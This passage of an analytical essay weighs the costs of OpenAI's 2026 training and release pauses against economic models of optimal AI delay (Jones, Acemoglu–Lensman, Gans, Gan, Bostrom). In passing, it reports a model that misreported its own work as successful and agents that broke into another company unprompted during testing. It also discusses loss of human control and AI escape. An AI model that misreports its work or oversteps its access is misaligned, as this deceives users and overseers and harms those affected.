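So the two-week pause set OpenAI back by at most about 0.6 points, roughly a twenty-eighth of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even the bottom row, which assumes that Astra would otherwise have been released on 20 July, gives a loss of at most 2 points. The real losses were probably smaller, because OpenAI kept doing other research and could run some of the postponed jobs later alongside new ones. The trend also follows the best model from any developer, and competitors kept releasing models.

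These figures measure ability, which is a poor guide to benefit. Epoch builds the index from test results, so a higher score means that a model can solve harder problems, whether or not anyone needs them solved. Another 0.6 points might greatly help a chemist whose problem is just too hard for the old model, but would do nothing for an accountant whose spreadsheets it already handles. The index also doesn't account for price or how many people can use a model.

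The calculation is also partly circular. It converts two weeks into points using the number of points that usually accumulate in two weeks, so the result alone adds no information beyond the length of the delay. It becomes useful when someone compares it with the gap between the delayed model and the others on sale.

### Subtracting the next best model

On 29 September, a day after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* said that it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in programming, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. Developers pay $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to Sol and $10 per million that it writes, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The release came during the second pause, which had stopped OpenAI from training its best models but not from selling finished ones.

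Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reported that Sol equalled GPT-6 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a computer-use test at about a seventh. Astra kept its lead in science, with the highest score on one test, 68.1 percent. It cost an average of $23.80 per task on that test, compared with $5.47 for Sol. These comparisons appear to come from OpenAI, which sells both models.

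OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, which suggests that Sol did not replace the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. After 28 September, customers who wanted the most capable model could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and those who cared more about price could switch to Sol. They lost whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to those two models, or to a rival such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month or two after GPT-6 Astra. On the usual trend, models improve by between one and three points on Epoch's index in that time.

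The cheaper model does not make up for that loss, because OpenAI could have released both. A company that saves 80 percent on its bills by moving from Astra to Sol would have saved the same amount if OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Astra. But Sol does shrink the group of people who would have bought the shelved model, leaving mainly those with the hardest work, including scientists.

Customers would have gained something from GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it sometimes misreported what it had done, which would have harmed the same customers.

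Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model completes 70 of 100 hard tasks and correctly reports the other 30 as failures. The new model completes 80 but reports 5 of its 20 failures as successes. Each completed task saves the customer $50, so the ten extra successes are worth $500. If each hidden failure costs $100 to find and fix, the five cancel that gain. At $200 each, the customer is better off with the old model.

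Much of the harm from a model that exceeds its instructions falls on the person using it. A wrongful delay is therefore less likely here than with the biology blocks, which deny scientists help in order to protect strangers. Some customers could still have benefited overall from the model, such as a mathematician who checks every proof by machine and would catch a false claim immediately. OpenAI could have offered them the model under supervision, as it offers its strongest cybersecurity features to testers.

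Astra's own delay in August is harder to assess, because OpenAI does not seem to have published an earlier release date. Customers waiting for it could use Anthropic's public models and OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mathematicians may have lost more than most customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems and had already helped to solve open ones.

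Astra's safeguards continued to affect users after its release. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI did not estimate in its September announcement how often that would happen.

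### From better models to finished work

A more capable model benefits the public only if people accomplish more with it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

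If the effect of a slightly better model is diluted in the same way, the percentage increase in releases would be about a sixth of the percentage increase in code. If Astra let programmers write 12 percent more code than the next best model did, they would release 2 percent more software. By the formula used earlier for drug design, waiting 27 days for Astra would then set their releases back by about half a day, compared with nearly three days if all the extra code turned into finished products. The sixth is only a rough guide, because the study measured the effect of AI tools in general rather than one model's lead over another, and because programmers may learn to use the extra code better.

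AI has also been slow to affect profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. A year of progress did not raise that share, so two more weeks probably would not have either. But gains could have grown at companies that already reported some without changing the share, and competition passes much of the benefit on to customers, which a survey of profits does not measure.

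The gain to users is a better starting point for an upper limit. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate it at $97 billion a year for Americans. Suppose this figure doubles over the next year solely because models improve. If every developer's models then arrived two weeks late and never caught up, Americans would lose about a twenty-sixth of the year's growth, or $3.7 billion.

That assumption is deliberately extreme. Benefits also grow because more people start using existing models, and only OpenAI's schedule slipped in this way. If a tenth of the growth depended on OpenAI's newest models, the loss would be $370 million. Counting users in other countries would raise both figures.

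OpenAI's framework would class a disaster costing $200 billion as severe. A loss of $370 million is justified if the pause lowers the chance of such a disaster by about 0.2 percentage points. If the loss is $3.7 billion, the reduction has to be about 1.9 points. A reduction of 0.2 points seems plausible for a company whose agents had just broken into another company without being told to, but 1.9 points is harder to defend, given that the same kind of fault recurred in September.

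### Cheap pauses and the precedent they set

There is a fairly strong case that the pauses did little harm. The halts with a stated length totaled 25 days, OpenAI kept releasing products, and probably few customers needed the specific ability that was delayed. Zvi Mowshowitz said he was "very happy to see this" when OpenAI announced the first pause, but added that details and follow-through mattered, according to the technology site tbreak. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that the hold on training would mean longer waits for autonomous agents. Ten days later, OpenAI had restarted its largest run, and Astra was on sale the following week.

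OpenAI paused its most important training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence it needed or set a deadline. In August, nobody outside the company could have known whether the pause would last ten days or two years. A short pause sets an awkward precedent, because the company or a regulator could later cite it as proof that open-ended pauses are harmless.

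An end date alone would not fix this, since OpenAI could then resume training with the fault still there. The September terms were better because they specified the gap to close and the testing to complete. OpenAI could have added a date for reviewing the pause and an estimate of what its customers would lose with each further week. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought that training was still suspended.

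Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "safety by press release" in remarks that tbreak quoted, and questioned whether a company's own promises can work without government supervision. Her objection also applies to the costs of delay. OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to start again, and only OpenAI had the data to show what its customers had lost.

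These pauses did little harm partly because engineers can find a gap in a network, close it and test the repair within days. A model that misreports its own work may need retraining, and nobody can say in advance whether that will succeed. In the remarks that Rai and NDTV Profit reported, Jain described the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra but named no test that a repaired version would have to pass.

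## Economic models of how long to wait, and the 2026 proposals to slow down

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total. In the same months, people inside the industry began to argue for slowing the whole field, perhaps by a year or two. Economists had taken up the question in 2023, after an open letter asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The economists' models help work out what someone has to believe about AI to think waiting is worthwhile, but they can't establish the right length of a pause, because most of their inputs are guesses.

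### How much risk faster growth would justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Society decides how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the income it has reached. It should stop when

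(value of a year of life) / (a year's consumption) = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction.

Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, so the ratio of the value of life to consumption starts at about 6. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of death. At a ratio of 6, that risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, so the gamble is worth taking. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and once the ratio reaches 10, the risk offsets the whole gain and they should stop.

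How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with the parameter γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. In that case the ratio equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. The ratio reaches 10 when c = 1.57, after about 4.5 years of 10 percent growth. By then the accumulated chance of extinction is about 4 percent.

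| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Accumulated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and people should never start using AI, even if γ is 1. Doubling the risk can therefore change the answer from 40 years of AI to none, and Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

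In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single risk taken at the start and calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, this limit is 4.9 percent. Even infinite wealth would raise it to only 7.1 percent, because of the ceiling on well-being. But if the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would rise to 29 percent, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does as people get richer.

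This is the best formal support for Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths. But the 29 percent maximum risk assumes that the alternative is never having the AI, whereas a delay only postpones the benefits. By Jones's formula, waiting one year, with ordinary growth and death rates in the meantime, is worthwhile if it lowers a 10 percent chance of extinction to about 9.5 percent. So someone willing to accept a large risk for the sake of longer lives can still want to wait a year to reduce it slightly. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, but he leaves this out of his calculations.

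A later extension of his model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, did calculate the best length of a pause. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind those results. After the correction, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones does so in the case of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones also counts a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk.

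### Waiting in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology if people can learn about the danger by waiting. Each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one might lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks, and some of the industries already using it would then be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology has become by that point, the more damage it does.

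In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. In their example, the chance starts at 20 percent and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. Industries where a disaster would do little damage should switch to the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. They assume that half the industries using the technology could not abandon it, and that the yearly damage from a disaster would be one to five times an industry's output. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth.

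If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60. In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them.

These long waits depend partly on the convenient assumption that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one. Early adopters would then risk a disaster for almost no gain, and by the model's formula no industry should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case. But when a developer has finished an AI model that is clearly better than its last one, users lose something from the first day of a delay.

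Acemoglu and Lensman also found that unregulated companies adopt too early because they don't bear all the damage. They suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it only in the industries where it could do the most harm, until the danger looks small enough. Anthropic's biology blocks on Fable 5 are a similar measure.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that some harms appear only through use, so people cannot learn about them by waiting. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once it is widespread.

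His model has two periods. A regulator decides how widely to allow a technology in the first period, sees whether harm appears, and decides again. Wider use raises the chance of noticing the harm. As an invented example, suppose a technology produces $100 million of benefits in each period but has a 35 percent chance of also doing $300 million of damage in each. Releasing it to everyone has an expected loss of $5 million in the first period. If the harm appears, the regulator withdraws the technology. If it doesn't, which has a 65 percent chance, the technology produces another $100 million in the second period. The release therefore has an expected value of $60 million overall.

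If users can't give the technology up, a harmful release continues to do damage in the second period, and the expected value falls to minus $10 million.

| Decision in the first period | Expected value if the release is reversible ($ million) | If it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 60 | −10 |
| Release to 46 percent of users | 25 | 10 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a test that detects half of harmful technologies | 30 | 30 |
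| Wait for a test that detects all of them | 65 | 65 |

The table also shows the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. With an irreversible release and a perfect test, waiting is worth $65 million, compared with $10 million for the best release without a test, so the option is worth $55 million. With a reversible release, the option is worth only $5 million, because the regulator can correct a mistake after the release. If the wait produces no information, it has no option value, and people still lose the benefits during the wait.

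Whether a developer should wait therefore depends on the harm it fears. Laboratory trials can partly show whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, and nobody can undo an epidemic, so waiting for results makes sense. But a developer can't easily learn in a laboratory how a model will affect schools. Gans points out that AI might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn. If the developer can change or withdraw the model, releasing it and watching its effects is usually better than waiting.

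In the irreversible case, the best choice without a test is a partial release, similar to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The comparison is imperfect because Gans assumes that wider use makes harm easier to notice. Vetted security teams at Apple and Microsoft can report that the model finds flaws, but their use reveals little about what criminals would do with it.

Gans's paper and Acemoglu and Lensman's conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gans's results are most relevant to harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to those of earlier information technology. He doesn't claim that people should find out by trial whether an AI would kill everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might speed up learning and that good rules against misuse could justify faster adoption.

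### What the 2026 proposals ask for

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so granting the request would not by itself delay any model. It would give governments the option to limit AI development, which they lack now because they can't enforce a limit without a way to check what companies are doing.

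In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a similar case for building up the government's ability to regulate while avoiding heavy rules in the short term. They argue that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. If they are right, governments can gain much of the option value without making patients wait. But this ability only helps if officials recognise the danger in time to use it.

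The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further than the letter and set out ways to slow American companies. Its proposals include:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, for example models at least nine months old
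- a cap on the chance of an existential catastrophe that each company may cause in a month, for example 1 percent, with outside assessors judging the risk.

During the proposed pause, customers would have more computing power for existing models but would wait longer for better ones. Under the minimum shares, only 5 percent of computing power would remain for making models more capable.

Under a cap of 1 percent a month, if three companies each stayed at the limit for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The cap is also hard to enforce, because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the monthly risk. Two honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a company would prefer the lower figure.

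The project focuses on reducing existential risk and bases its limit on delay on the race between countries. It estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On this reasoning, the leader could delay for about a year before losing its lead. The estimate covers the lost lead but not what customers would lose, which would have to be added.

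In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei argued that slower progress could give safety research and testing another year or two, according to the summary in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University. Amodei also thinks today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, an extra month now reduces the danger more than it would have in 2023, which is a good reason to have waited until now to slow down.

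A one-year delay would be about 15 times as long as OpenAI's two pauses combined. At the recent rate of progress, it would leave people with models roughly as far behind as GPT-5 was behind GPT-6 Astra. Amodei has reason to take such a delay seriously, because he expects powerful AI to speed up biology tenfold. If that speedup started a year late, patients would at times be about ten years of ordinary medical progress behind where they would otherwise have been.

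Writers like Andreessen consider that loss a sufficient objection. Under the break-even rule, they would also have to show that the extra time would not reduce the danger enough to make up for the loss. They could argue that if a rival country needs only a year to catch up, a two-year slowdown in one country could put a less careful developer in the lead. Amodei's proposal for two extra years therefore depends on other countries slowing down too.

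A slowdown could also lead to a dangerous rush. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement left large amounts of computing power unused, AI might advance extremely fast once the agreement ended. People would have lost a year of benefits and would have less time to react during the most dangerous stage.

Companies also disagree with their critics about who should set the pace. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that elected governments, not any single company or interest group, should do so through democratic processes. This would remove a company's conflict of interest, but governments have their own bias towards delay, as the critics of drug regulation complained.

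### A limit on danger against a limit on delay

Gan examines whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. His model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months. A company divides its computing power among making models more capable (50 percent), making them safer (5 percent) and serving customers (45 percent).

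The catastrophe in this economic model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk comes from running a capable AI system and builds up with every month the system is in use. The rest comes from training a stronger system and depends on how far the company advances, however long that takes. Slowing down without doing anything else therefore increases the total risk, because people are exposed to each system for longer and the company still takes the same steps. Delay reduces the risk only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

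Gan sets the ceiling at about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. Without any safety research, the danger of running the final model would be 57 times as high, enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. Safety research has to halve that danger 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least

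5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.

The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the two promises. Keeping both would require productivity of at least 57 percent of the assumed value.

The choice between a limit on danger and a limit on delay matters most when safety research is less productive than expected. Under a limit on danger, development waits until the models are safe enough. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A fixed pause, or fixed shares of computing power, would keep the finishing date the same but raise the risk of catastrophe. The shortfall in research would then hurt everyone exposed to that risk, including people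 who never use AI, rather than mainly people waiting for better AI.

Timing also matters, because about three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the very start, with research computing power moved to safety, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The benefit shrinks the longer the company waits, and after about month 16 a pause would increase the danger, because people would be living with a powerful model and little later risk would be left to reduce. This result assumes that early safety research stays useful for later models. If half of its value were lost over time and stronger models made safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause would be month 9.

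### Where the 8 percent comes from

Gan's headline result is that a policy he calls "learn-then-replay" cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, from 75 percent at full speed, but gives up 13 percent of five years' AI services. The policy differs from both a simple pause and the danger limit alone. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops its models exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes only 12.5 percent of it and the other 87.5 percent goes to safety research.

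Customers get no AI services until month 30, which is hard to recognise from the five-year figure of 13 percent. That figure is low because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, a thousandfold increase over the five years, so most of the value arrives in the later years. A patient who needs help in the first two years does not benefit from better services in the fifth. Gan's model includes only one company, so it also leaves out whatever customers could get from other companies' existing AI models.

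The 75 percent risk at full speed and the 8 percent risk under learn-then-replay assume different levels of productivity in safety research. The first uses the level Gan assumes, and the second uses 69 percent of that level, the lowest at which learn-then-replay achieves both promised results. At the lower level, the risk at full speed would be about 88 percent by his formulas, compared with 8 percent under learn-then-replay. At the higher level, the risks would be 75 percent and 2 percent. Learn-then-replay therefore reduces risk by more than a comparison of 75 percent with 8 percent suggests.

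A regulator who could be sure that safety research had the higher productivity could choose a version in which users lose much less over five years. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then give customers 38.9 percent of its computing power during development. Users would lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, though still about half of the first two years', and the remaining risk would also be 8 percent. Better evidence about how well safety research works could spare users most of the five-year loss.

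No such evidence exists yet, and the main inputs are judgments. Gan took the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the one-year lead over a rival from an example by the AI Futures Project. The project also guessed that a system of outside risk assessments and a government cap would lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and calculated from this that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The paper is therefore not evidence that a pause reduces risk, because Gan assumed that it does.

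Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. A forecasting group gave a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and the median AI researcher in surveys gave 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent and safety research removed the same share of it, learn-then-replay would lower it to about 0.3 percent. Customers would lose as much as before, but the risk would fall by less than 5 percentage points instead of 67. That reduction could still justify the loss if the disaster were extinction-level. Gan does not settle whether it would, because the paper doesn't measure risk and services in the same units.

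A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines how much a company could reduce risk without delaying the development of its models. The company could take extra computing power for safety from its customers, mostly in the early months. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, a starting risk of 75 percent would fall to 51 percent, and a starting risk of 25 percent would fall to 14 percent. Like the other paper's results, these reductions depend on how well safety research works.

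Gan finds that when research already takes more than about 64 percent of a company's computing power, customers lose less if the company makes room for safety work by slowing research than by taking computing power from them. At that level, a small cut to research causes little delay. In one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, its customers would lose less by waiting somewhat longer for better models than by giving up more of the service they already have.

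## Bostrom's calculation of the best date for superintelligence

Unlike Gan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures danger and benefits in the same unit, years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than themselves if they want everyone now alive to have as much good life as possible. His working paper is the most developed version of the claim that delaying AI causes deaths. It shocked some readers because he had spent more than twenty years warning that AI and other technologies might destroy humanity.

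### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for a fatal disease, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for very little. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so refusing to build it would mean accepting those deaths. The surgery comparison also allows for delay, since a patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon.

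Bostrom calculates from a person-affecting view, an ethical view that counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice he counts only people now alive. On this view, a disaster that kills everyone is terrible because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, but it doesn't matter that nobody is born afterwards. Bostrom doesn't claim that the view is right, but told readers that it might be part of a more complicated and plausible one, and that he wanted to see what this part implies by itself.

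### Launch now or never

The simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch they have 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). Neither input needs to be exact. Death rates of 0.05 and 0.08 percent give 2,000 and 1,250 years, which put the limit at 98 and 96.8 percent.

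The highest acceptable risk depends far more on whether medicine can stop ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, Bostrom calculates that people should accept a risk of up to 33 percent. By the same formula, the limit would be 11 percent for five extra years and 2.4 percent for one.

### Waiting for safer AI

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. In his formula, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

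(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress. For progress of 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105.

Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also lowers the share of people who survive by about 2 percentage points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

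The formula gives a launch point of about 69 percent if safety research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, 19 percent if it removes 10 percent, and 3 percent if it removes half. People should launch soon if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and they can also launch soon if it is very fast, because the work is quickly done. The longest waits occur when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

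Launching superintelligence on the best date can still be extremely dangerous. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best date is 9.4 years away, and launching then carries a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

### How the refinements move the date

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* add three refinements, each on top of the one before.

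| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Every year of life counts equally | Later years count less (3% discount) | Life is also twice as good after launch | Each extra year is also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, 10% progress | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 20% risk, 50% progress | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
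| 50% risk, 1% progress | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% risk, 10% progress | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting moves the date later, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. By Bostrom's formulas, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

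If life would be better after the launch, the best date is earlier and the limit rises again, to 72 percent if life is twice as good. A better life also changes the effect of discounting. If life would improve enough, a higher discount rate can bring the launch forward, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. But with 3 percent discounting and 10 percent safety progress, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

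Bostrom also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as a life gets longer. Using estimates from health economics, he assumes that doubling the good life someone has ahead makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. This makes people less willing to gamble the life they have, so the best date moves later and the limit for an immediate launch falls to about 61 percent.

Giving priority to the worse off makes the best date earlier, though Bostrom doesn't calculate by how much. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and are more likely to die during a delay. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

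The result would change if a life were complete at about 70. The young would then have the strongest claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of the full life that older people had already had. Bostrom rejects this idea, citing a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by giving everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. Using that death rate in his basic formula lengthens the best wait for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress from eight months to about 11 years. The correction is smaller when life after the launch is much better, because everyone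 then loses something by waiting. With 3 percent discounting and life twice as good, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting a little over two years.

### Fast development, then a short pause

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today. In a later version, Bostrom separates the time before the capability exists from a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work.

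In Bostrom's scenarios, research removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk each year until the capability exists. The rate then rises to 70 percent a year for perhaps a few months, drops to 25 percent for about another year, then to 5 or 10 percent, and eventually to 2 percent.

The best pause is usually between a few months and a few years, because the risk needed to justify waiting rises as safety progress slows. Under the launch formula, with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, waiting is worthwhile during the fastest stage of progress if the risk is above about 3 percent, and during the next stage if it is above 12 percent. Once progress slows to 5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is still above 37 percent.

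In many scenarios people should also develop the capability sooner than they otherwise would, partly to reach the productive stage earlier. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also considers a launch that depends on test results. Nobody knows the initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail a test. The average risk has fallen to 40 percent by the first test. Under his assumptions, a pass then lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The best policy is to launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, which is impossible with a fixed launch date.

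This supports safety frameworks that tie release to tests and safeguards, rather than pauses of a fixed length. A threshold that stops release but not development fits Bostrom's reasoning especially well, because the developer can finish the system and then study it. OpenAI's High threshold works this way. Its Critical threshold, which can also halt development, may delay the stage at which Bostrom expects the most safety progress.

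However, Bostrom's models place all the danger at launch, assuming that a finished system can do no harm in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a thief could steal a model and use it before its release. If a superintelligence could escape while researchers were studying it, a threshold that only stopped its release would not prevent the escape. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but expects his reasoning to hold for a more gradual process.

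The calculation also has little bearing on the delay of one ordinary model. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks would have postponed a cure for ageing by nine weeks only if it had delayed superintelligence by as long.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. If governments ignore warnings and no disaster follows, they may stop listening to the people who gave them. Badly written rules could slow useful applications and burden safety researchers with paperwork without reducing the danger.

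Development might continue in secret or move to less careful companies and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, where the public would have less oversight. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating. A campaign that stresses AI's strategic importance could also intensify the race.

A pause might cause a recession and make people more pessimistic and hostile to one another. Some campaigners might turn to violence, while AI companies might unite against their critics and sideline their safety researchers. Governments could build a system of control that outlasts the reason for it.

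Delay also carries other risks. People would be exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which a better system might have reduced. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, which could lead to a rush once it ended, as the AI Futures Project also fears. Or the pause might never end, because each generation of leaders found a reason to put off the launch.

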